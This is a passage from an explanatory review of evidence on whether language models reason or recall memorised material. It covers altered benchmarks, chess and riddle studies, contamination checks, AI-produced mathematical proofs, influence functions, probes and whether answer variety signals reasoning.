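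They also argue that practice can turn reasoning into comprehension. A model that has seen three questions like those in GSM8K may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. But the number of examples doesn't show whether a model is reasoning, because it could also use 10,000 examples to learn a procedure and then apply it step by step. One way to tell the difference is to change the problem.

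### Altered problems

If a model answers an altered problem correctly, it can't have done so by recalling the answer to the original. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the new version may be more difficult or less clear, or the model may have reasoned but made a mistake.

GSM-Symbolic, an early benchmark of this kind, turned GSM8K questions into 100 templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. A model that answers a new version correctly can't be recalling the old answer, but it could still be putting the new numbers into a stored template.

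In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still had to add up to the total number of casualties. The model is given the text, so it doesn't need any outside facts.

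All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, making about 1.8 times as many errors. Familiar content helped the models, but usually not by supplying a ready-made answer, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions were correct for the real article.

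Some of the help from stored facts may come in reading the text rather than reasoning about it, since accuracy also fell, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, on questions whose answers the text states outright. Stored facts can also interfere. As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. A half-altered text makes false statements about real people and events, which can conflict with what the model has stored.

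The same weakness appears in programming. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict the results of tests in real software projects. All seven did worse when the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs but kept the logic.

### Riddles without a trick

Changing what kind of thinking a problem needs is a stronger test than changing its names and numbers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and still leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation beyond counting three days.

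Nine models answered every question ten times. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from giving a clever reinterpretation where a literal answer would do.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The model with the best recall reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more completely a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of retrieval, because a general lack of ability would have lowered accuracy on both versions.

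Some of the gap between models and people may come from the study's design. Asking how something ordinary is possible encourages a search for a trick, and a few altered riddles, such as "What is not full of holes and can still hold water?", have no obvious answer. The people read the same wording, but each saw three original and three altered riddles, which may have alerted them that not every question had a trick. The models received each question separately and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, without the extended reasoning that many of them can do.

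The models weren't equally affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across the two kinds of question and usually answered literally when there was no trick. The study therefore shows that success on famous riddles is poor evidence of flexible reasoning, but not that all language models share the same limit.

Variety doesn't help a model that has a second approach but fails to use it when it should. In the earlier example with methods A and B, the most successful model picked the right method for each step. The models in the riddle study can evidently answer both literally and inventively, but they often choose between the two by how a question looks.

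### Chess positions with few precedents

Researchers usually can't search the training data of leading models. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got round this by using public records to estimate how familiar a problem is. They gave models 1,500 chess positions and asked for the strongest move in each. There were 500 of each kind:

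- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- unusual positions, reached by ten random moves from each side and absent from the database;
- random positions, with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

At the lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of unusual ones and 51.6% of random ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a model that worked out which moves were legal should not break them so much more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their most robust evidence that the models depend on familiar patterns.

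The figures for Claude Opus overstate the problem somewhat, because the study counts a move as illegal if it isn't written in valid notation. Of all Claude's answers, 14.4% had this fault, nearly half of those counted as illegal, compared with under 0.5% for Gemini. The researchers found the same pattern when they read the moves in a second notation, so formatting can't explain the whole effect.

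The quality of the moves is weaker evidence because the positions also differ in difficulty. The study measures quality in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, lost per move. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, had an average loss that ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns depending on the kind of position. Random positions may be less familiar to that program too, but some are probably just harder.

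When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning effort, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that the relative gap between familiar and random positions widened, and that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in random positions. They suggest that written reasoning mostly amplifies memory.

The same figures can also be read more favourably. They imply that reasoning cut the average loss from about 846 to 299 centipawns in random positions, and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. The reduction in centipawns was far larger where there was least to remember, although GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens there. Losing 299 centipawns per move, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, is still very poor chess. GPT-5 seems able to work out some of what it can't recall, but not reliably.

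### Contamination and publication dates

Researchers check for contamination by searching the training data for test problems, or by looking for signs that a model has memorised them. One example is the completion test in the riddle study, since a model that can finish an obscure problem word for word was almost certainly trained on it. The study's researchers adapted the test from work by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that some gains from RLVR on Qwen models came from leaked benchmarks rather than better reasoning.

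Many of the experiments on variety trained Qwen models and tested them on public benchmarks, so this finding affects how far their results can be trusted. Comparisons between two training methods are more reliable when both start from the same model, because the stored problems are the same, although one method could still draw out more of them. Comparisons between model families are less reliable because one model may have stored more of the test than the other. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, for example, a small Qwen model improved much more on MATH-500 than a Llama model with more varied answers. If the Qwen model had stored more of the test, that gap is weaker evidence about both variety and reasoning. Countdown and other generated puzzles largely avoid this problem, because a program can create new ones for every test.

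A check can also overstate contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked the model to restore it. By their criteria, the average model showed signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. But a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from its context, so restoring one doesn't show that the model has seen the question. Restoring a wrong option word for word is stronger evidence of memorisation, and the models did this only 14.2% of the time on average.

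That study also appears to contain errors. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 29% of the original questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or read its answers. The average accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another. The study shows that MMLU questions are widely available online, but its estimate of how many the models have memorised is unreliable.

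A simpler safeguard is to test a model on problems published after its training data ends, since it can't have stored those problems or their published answers. This requires knowing when the data ends, and it works only until newer models are trained. A 2025 competition is a clean test for a model trained on data up to 2024, but not for one trained in 2026. A new problem may also closely resemble an old one, so the model could still use a familiar template even though it can't recall the answer. The safeguard also fails if the model can search the web, where it may find the problem and its answer.

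### Problems with no published answer

Problems with unpublished answers make an even stronger test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from experts in theoretical physics. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. With web search and a computer for calculations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search, it got 46 right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right both with and without web search.

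The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, where the solver extends a known result with known techniques. One concerns the Page time of a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole. An earlier paper had treated a similar case in five dimensions, and this problem is set in four. The solver has to adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. This took a co-author of the earlier paper about a day.

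Some leakage is possible, because a few of the experts used AI tools to work out their answers, but it is unlikely to explain the high score. The researchers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. The model's answers matched the experts' corrected solutions. If the model had copied leaked solutions to those problems, it would have copied the errors.

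Memory still played a large part. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the research literature, and the best models did nearly as well without looking the formulas up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature. Most of these solutions fall in the part of the table's range where a model applies remembered procedures to new particulars, and some probably combine several procedures.

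Weaker models sometimes failed by reusing familiar results that did not apply. On the black string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the earlier paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged in four dimensions. On another problem, even Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a published paper instead of those given in the question. These errors resemble those on the altered riddles, where models also answered the familiar version of the question.

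### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can't recall a whole proof that nobody had written before, although it may remember every method it uses. Proofs of open problems are therefore the strongest behavioural evidence against simple recall.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it has a consistent mathematical definition there. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A computer had checked the proof, but such a check can't establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They set stronger tests, which the proof passed.

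They also reported that the construction relies on earlier work that OpenAI had not properly credited. The proof is new, but important parts of the approach come from that earlier work.

In another result from the following month, OpenAI's system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. One can walk between any two corners along the edges, and the conjecture limits how many edges the shortest route can need. Hirsch originally suggested that n − d edges always suffice for a shape with n faces in d dimensions. The mathematician Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more. The polynomial version makes the weaker claim that the limit is some polynomial in n and d.

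Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers disagreed before this result about whether the conjecture was true. The model therefore couldn't have relied on a consensus even for whether it was true or false.

The clearest account of where such a proof comes from concerns an earlier result, from May 2026, on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's announcement, most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture. In the riddle study, by contrast, models often gave the familiar answer even though it was wrong.

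The methods, however, had clear precedents. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) concluded that the argument relies crucially on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* described it as a clever application of existing ideas with no genuinely new technique, while Quanta Magazine called it innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The two descriptions are compatible because the proof combines known procedures in a new way, which is the last point on the range.

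A similar case comes from quantum information theory. The question was how quickly the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI proof of the strongest expected result starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped. It overcomes the limits of that approach with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew.

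A proof can contain a new idea rather than only combine old tools. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 by the novelty of their main idea. It traces a construction that performs computations with a fluid flow to three known ingredients, but it classifies the main device in a proof about ionisation as new. That device uses imprecise observations of where an atom's electrons are. It is hard to be confident that an idea is new, because it may have a precedent in a field the reader doesn't know.

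These proofs support one premise of the argument for variety, that many hard problems can be solved by combining known skills. They don't show how the models acquired those skills, or whether training on several solutions to easy problems would have helped. A model can learn techniques from different fields without ever solving any problem in two ways.

### Why one kind of system can do both

Language models can settle famous conjectures and also fail a riddle with its trick removed. The riddle study used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the physics study used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may do better on the altered riddles, as Gemini 3.1 Pro already did. But differences between the models probably don't fully explain the contrast, because the conditions also differed greatly.

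The models in the riddle study answered briefly, without extended reasoning. In the physics study, the two strongest models worked at their highest reasoning setting, could write and run programs, and had at least eight hours for each problem. That is enough time to notice that a formula is for the wrong number of dimensions. But more effort isn't a complete remedy. In the study of fictitious texts, raising GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium effort improved its accuracy on both real and fictitious versions but left a gap of about 4 points between them.

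A system writing proofs can also try again when a mathematician or a proof checker rejects a faulty one, whereas each wrong answer to a riddle counts against the model. If a model had a 50.7% chance of answering an altered riddle correctly, and a checker could recognise the right answer, five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, as a model that has memorised a riddle will tend to repeat the same mistake. A system that is unreliable on any one attempt can still produce a correct proof if it makes enough attempts and a checker rejects the faulty ones.

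The evidence from new proofs is also selective, because people hear about the open problems that AI systems solve but rarely about how many they tried without success. Yuen had given the same open problem to GPT-5.5 about a month before the proof appeared, and it made little progress. A new proof shows that a system can sometimes combine known methods in a new way, while a fixed set of altered riddles measures how often a model is misled. A system could produce new proofs and still be misled often.

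The same tendency may contribute to both results. A model that readily connects a problem with similar material it has stored will find useful methods in distant fields, but it will also mistake an ordinary question for a famous riddle. Success depends on whether the model then adapts what it remembers to the problem. On the black string problem, the five-dimensional paper was a good place to start, and the models that failed were those that didn't change its formulas.

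## Evidence on memory from training data and from inside the model

Besides testing a model's answers, researchers can trace an answer back to the training data, train a model on data they fully control, or examine what happens inside a model as it answers.

In each case, the evidence is stronger if researchers changed something to test a link than if they only observed it. For example, if certain values inside a model are high whenever it solves equations, that is a correlation, and the values might only reflect the presence of an x. If the model stops solving equations when researchers change those values but can still do everything else, that is much better evidence that it uses them to solve equations.

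### Tracing an answer to training documents

The most direct way to measure a training document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. An influence function estimates the outcome from the trained model alone, by calculating how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training.

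A model with one parameter illustrates this. Its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its parameter is their average, 5. Giving the 9 more weight initially raises the average at a rate of 9 − 5 = 4 per unit of weight. Removing the 9 takes away a weight of one third, so the estimated change is −4/3 and the estimated new average is about 3.67. The true new average is 3. The estimate is poor because removing the 9 removes a third of the data, but it would be much better for one number among millions.

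For a language model, the calculation is

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer and L is the model's loss on the document (how badly it predicts the text). The gradients ∇f and ∇L give the rate at which f and L change with each parameter. The Hessian H describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers as independent and leaves out the attention parameters, which control how information moves between tokens.

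Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere. Ranking every pre-training document for a single question would take about as much computation as pre-training itself, so they sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) and ranked those for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

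| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents with methods for calculating slopes included a JavaScript function and an exam question about the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, as one would expect if the model had learned a general method from it. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. However, some of the correlation among the reasoning questions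 seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures rather than retrieving answers. Their evidence that procedures matter is stronger than their evidence that the models didn't use stored answers. An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, and a search of part of the sample found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. The search also found answers to individual steps of 13 arithmetic questions, outside the 500 most influential documents, but answers to only three steps across all the slope and equation questions. The models might also have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple mathematics, particularly because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

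### How far to trust the estimates

An influence function estimates how changing the training data would affect a model, without retraining it. To check the estimates, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential examples from some fine-tuning datasets and retrained the models. Accuracy on two reading tests fell further than when they removed the same number of examples at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data and reading, but not for pre-training data and mathematics.

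A later test gives more reason for caution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first for 70% of questions. When 50 documents stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked only 45% of them in the top 50. On invented rules for sorting objects, which are closer to reasoning, no method of this kind found more than 32% of the right documents.

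Part of the problem is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. A token's weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a token at 99% counts one fiftieth as much as one at 50%. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

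Both weaknesses could affect the results for arithmetic. Many documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, and a model will predict the 21 with near certainty. Documents containing such calculations may therefore have mattered more than their scores suggest.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes tracing facts over a whole training set of 160 billion tokens, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. That training set is 64 times the size of the sample Ruis and colleagues used. But the study is about facts, so it can't show whether the result for procedures holds at that scale.

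Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, worked on a smaller scale, with about 17,000 written solutions for SFT, but followed up their estimates by retraining. The estimates suggested that hard mathematics problems helped most and easy ones little. When they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones, and hard programming problems with easy ones, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME and from 77.2% to 78.2% on MATH-500. The AIME gain amounts to only three problems, and the opposite replacement also raised the AIME score, to 13%.

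Many of the training solutions include a search for another approach after the right answer has been reached. Kou and colleagues also cut these passages and trained the model again, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.2% to 73.8%, a loss of 17 problems. Seeing a second approach next to the first may therefore help, much as comparing methods helped the pupils in Rittle-Johnson and Star's study. But the cuts also made the solutions shorter, and Du and colleagues found that longer solutions can help even when the number of solutions stays the same.

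### Training from scratch on known problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided contamination by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. In each problem, some quantities depend on others. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the shortest way to find Y is to calculate X and then Y, without calculating E. The actual problems embed such relations in sentences about schools, classrooms and backpacks. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

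The harder problems have at least 90 trillion solution templates, even ignoring names and numbers, which is too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store. The researchers also used different templates for training and testing. They trained one model on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21, then tested both on longer ones.

| Longest training problems | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy on longer problems | Accuracy on the longest problems tested |
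|---|---|---|---|
| 15 operations | 99.1% | 91.8% (20 operations) | 76.8% (23 operations) |
| 21 operations | 99.4% | 94.4% (28 operations) | 82.8% (32 operations) |

This is very good evidence that a model can learn a procedure from shorter problems and use it on longer ones, because the model had no other source to learn from. But the second model got only 83% of the 32-operation problems right. It would have got about 99% right if each operation had the same small chance of error at every length, so longer problems must be harder in some way besides having more operations.

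One possibility is that planning becomes less reliable. The models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need, which suggests they had identified the necessary ones in advance. The full version of the work, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tested this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a particular piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained a probe to predict whether each quantity was needed for the answer.

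Before the model began writing its solution, the probe was right about 99.6% of quantities in problems with 21 operations and 95.5% in those with 32. A long problem has many quantities, so even a small drop in accuracy could cause errors in many plans. Other probes showed that the model had already computed which quantities depended on which, including some that weren't needed to answer the question.

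The probes also tracked the model's mistakes. One probe predicted whether a quantity was both needed and ready to calculate next. It was right at least 97% of the time overall, but only 40% to 61% of the time for the first wrong quantity in a faulty solution. In many of these cases, the model's activations had already represented the wrong quantity as the next one to calculate.

This evidence is all correlational, because probes read the activations without changing them. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The link with mistakes makes that less likely, but a stronger test would be to change the plan inside the model and check whether the written solution changes too.

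### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that memorisation and transfer can increase together. The study used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights, then Ann is the knight and Bob is the knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, the roles are reversed. A model that repeated a memorised answer to the first puzzle would get the second one wrong.

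The researchers' memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change, it scores (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. The score can also count ordinary mistakes as memorisation, but mistakes alone wouldn't explain why it was generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

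Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of characters. On training puzzles with eight characters, the score reached about 0.5. Yet training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes too, even when the training data contained answers without written steps. Accuracy improved more on puzzles with up to six characters than on larger ones.

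As training went on, the memorisation score rose, even though the model failed the changed version of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. Both can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. Suppose a model starts by solving 40% of its training puzzles and fails the changed version of 80% of those, for a score of 0.32. If it later solves all of them and fails the changed version of only half, it has become more consistent, but its score has risen to 0.5.

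Some habits were much harder to change. When the rules made knights the liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, probably because the models still treated knights as truth-tellers, as in the usual puzzles. The models made the same kind of error on the altered riddles.

These models, unlike the ones Ye and colleagues trained, had already been through pre-training and may have seen similar puzzles there, so fine-tuning could have drawn out a method they already had. The experiment still shows that a model can memorise a problem's answer and still learn a method that works on other problems, so evidence that a model has memorised answers isn't evidence that it can't reason.

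### Directions and weights

Other researchers have looked for a difference between reasoning and recall inside existing models. For each prompt, a model's activations at a given layer can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prompt can be scored by how far that point lies in a chosen direction. In 2025, Hong and colleagues reported that a single direction separates prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. They also reported that intervening on the model by shifting its activations along this direction affected performance on reasoning tasks.

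In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested how stable such a direction is in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions matched for length. One direction classified 99.75% of them correctly. But a simple classifier using only the words in each prompt got 96% right, so the direction may mostly detect mathematical vocabulary. Factual questions also don't test memory alone, since a model can sometimes infer the answer.

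Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with RLVR on GSM8K. A direction recalculated for this version still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it was about 63 degrees from the original direction on average (a cosine of 0.453). In some middle layers, the angle was closer to 90 degrees.

The change matters for a training method called DiRL, which measures a direction of this kind before RLVR and uses it throughout to guide the model's exploration. The direction may remain useful for training, but by the end it may no longer represent the difference between reasoning and recall. Nabi compared only two versions of one small model and didn't change any activations to see what the direction does.

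In 2025, Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire separated the parts of a model's weights that matter for many texts from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the more specialised parts, the model became much worse at reciting training text. It also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied passage were affected much less.

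The damage to arithmetic suggests that we can't neatly class each subject as either reasoning or memory. A model may plan a solution with widely shared weights and do the arithmetic with much more specialised ones. The damage doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised each sum, since a general procedure for arithmetic could also depend on specialised weights.

### When writing helps a model remember

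Written reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when they don't require working anything out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models two sets of 1,000 mostly simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k than on a single attempt. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on one set at some values of k. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than the others.

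To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Much of the gain on a single attempt therefore didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. But filler didn't match ordinary reasoning over many attempts, and very long filler made results worse.

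The content of the reasoning helped by bringing up related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named the wrong person. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, facts worked considerably better than filler.

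These are interventions on the written text, so they are good evidence that the recalled facts help produce the answer. The evidence that false facts lead to wrong answers is weaker. On EntityQuestions, answers were correct 71.1% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

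An improvement from written reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model derived the answer. In mathematics, too, writing about a problem could help a model recall a formula before applying it. Higher pass@k can also come from better recall, without any new method.

### Procedures reused on harder problems

These studies make it likely that models can learn procedures from easy problems and reuse them on harder ones. Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence, but their longer problems needed more steps of the same kind. Each training problem came with one worked solution, so this kind of transfer doesn't seem to require several solutions to the same problem.

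The evidence for transfer between different kinds of problem is weaker. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, a document's influence on slope questions mostly didn't predict its influence on questions about arithmetic or equations, as one would expect if the model learned a separate procedure for each task. Code was unusually influential on all three tasks, so some material may teach more widely useful skills, but the study didn't identify any such skills.

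*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models could transfer their reasoning to rare contexts after reinforcement learning only if pre-training had included at least a little material from those contexts. This fits the premise that RLVR strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. It also gives some reason to include uncommon methods early in training, although an uncommon context isn't the same as a second method for a familiar problem.

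A model may not need to keep every procedure in its weights. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that extracts procedures from existing written solutions, stores them outside the model and retrieves relevant ones for each new problem. The system improved several open models' performance on mathematics, science and programming. If the store contains a method that a model has stopped using, the model may be able to use it again without further training, which would make losing variety during RLVR less harmful.

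## Whether varied answers are a sign of reasoning

Variety in a model's answers looks like a promising sign of reasoning, and checking for it would take less work than tracing training data or examining activations. A person who can solve a problem in two ways probably understands it, and can try the other way if one fails. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, arguing that a model that has gone beyond memorisation can give diverse outputs, while one that has only memorised tends to repeat its training data.

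### A table and a calculator

A program could store ten solutions to each easy Countdown puzzle, each from a different solution mode, and print one at random. Its answers would always be right, and its mode diversity would be 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, far above that of any leading model. But it couldn't solve a six-number puzzle, or even a four-number puzzle missing from its table.

A language model could plausibly memorise a table of solutions to a card game with a target of 24. Four cards worth 1 to 13 make only 1,820 possible hands, so a table with up to ten solutions for each hand would have at most 18,200 entries.

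A calculator that adds numbers column by column, carrying where necessary, always uses the same method, so its mode diversity is zero. Yet it correctly adds numbers that nobody has ever given it, up to the length of its display.

Variety is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for solving harder problems. The calculator arguably doesn't understand addition and can do nothing else, so it shows only that variety is unnecessary when harder problems need more of the same steps. But a single procedure can also handle problems that need different steps. A program that tries every Countdown expression in a fixed order and stops at the first that works can solve six-number puzzles that need an unusual opening, even though it gives the same solution to a given puzzle every time.

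Similarly, a language model may repeat one solution just because it reaches that one first. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses search procedures to predict which of several valid solutions a model will favour, then tests the predictions by changing the order of the search. It also cites an experiment on puzzles with three to eight solutions, in which models gave less varied solutions than people did. Reflecting the board changed which solutions the models gave.

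### When variety is evidence

Variety could still be evidence of reasoning if models that reason give varied solutions more often than models that recite. Suppose half of all models reason on some task and the other half recite. If 60% of the reasoning models and 30% of the reciting models give varied solutions, then seeing varied solutions raises the chance that a model reasons from 50% to 67%. If 60% of both groups give varied solutions, the chance stays at 50%.

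Research on contamination has tested whether the variety of a model's answers can show what it trained on. One detection method, introduced in *Generalization or Memorization*, samples many answers to a problem and treats unusually similar ones as a sign that the model trained on it. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested this method on small models (70 to 410 million parameters) after adding test problems to their training data. For one fully fine-tuned model whose training data contained each leaked GSM8K problem once, the variety of answers distinguished leaked problems from new ones no better than chance. Perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text, separated them perfectly.

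The method worked much better when each leaked problem appeared ten times in the data, classifying 96% of problems correctly, because the model had begun to reproduce the training solutions. Varied answers therefore don't show that a problem is new to a model, though near-identical answers can be a sign of memorisation in models like these.

Near-identical answers are weaker evidence of memorization after RLVR, which also narrows a model's answers to problems it hasn't trained on. They are weaker evidence on some tasks too. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) points out that multiple-choice questions leave little room for variation, so a method that looks for near-identical answers can wrongly identify them as leaked.

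Asking a model for a second solution is a somewhat better way to detect whether it trained on a problem than waiting for one to appear. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed models their own first solution and asked for a different one. They then compared how the model's uncertainty changed from token to token in the two solutions. The patterns tended to be more alike for problems used in RLVR.

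Given one problem from RLVR and one new problem, this test ranked them correctly 70% of the time for a Qwen model and 64% for a DeepSeek model. The method based on sampled variety scored 51% and 50%, and guessing would score 50%. However, a model that repeats its first approach may have learned a sound method for that problem, so the test shows more directly that a model has trained on a problem than that it isn't reasoning. The test also doesn't check whether the second solution is correct.

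A model's activations may be more informative than its answers. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in three models trained with RLVR. For problems from the training data, the activations generally shifted more than for new problems when the researchers blanked out key information, and varied less when they reworded the problem. For one of the models, a score based on these changes ranked trained and new problems correctly 80% of the time. But all the new problems came from the 2026 AIME and the trained ones came from other sources, so the score might partly reflect differences between the sources.

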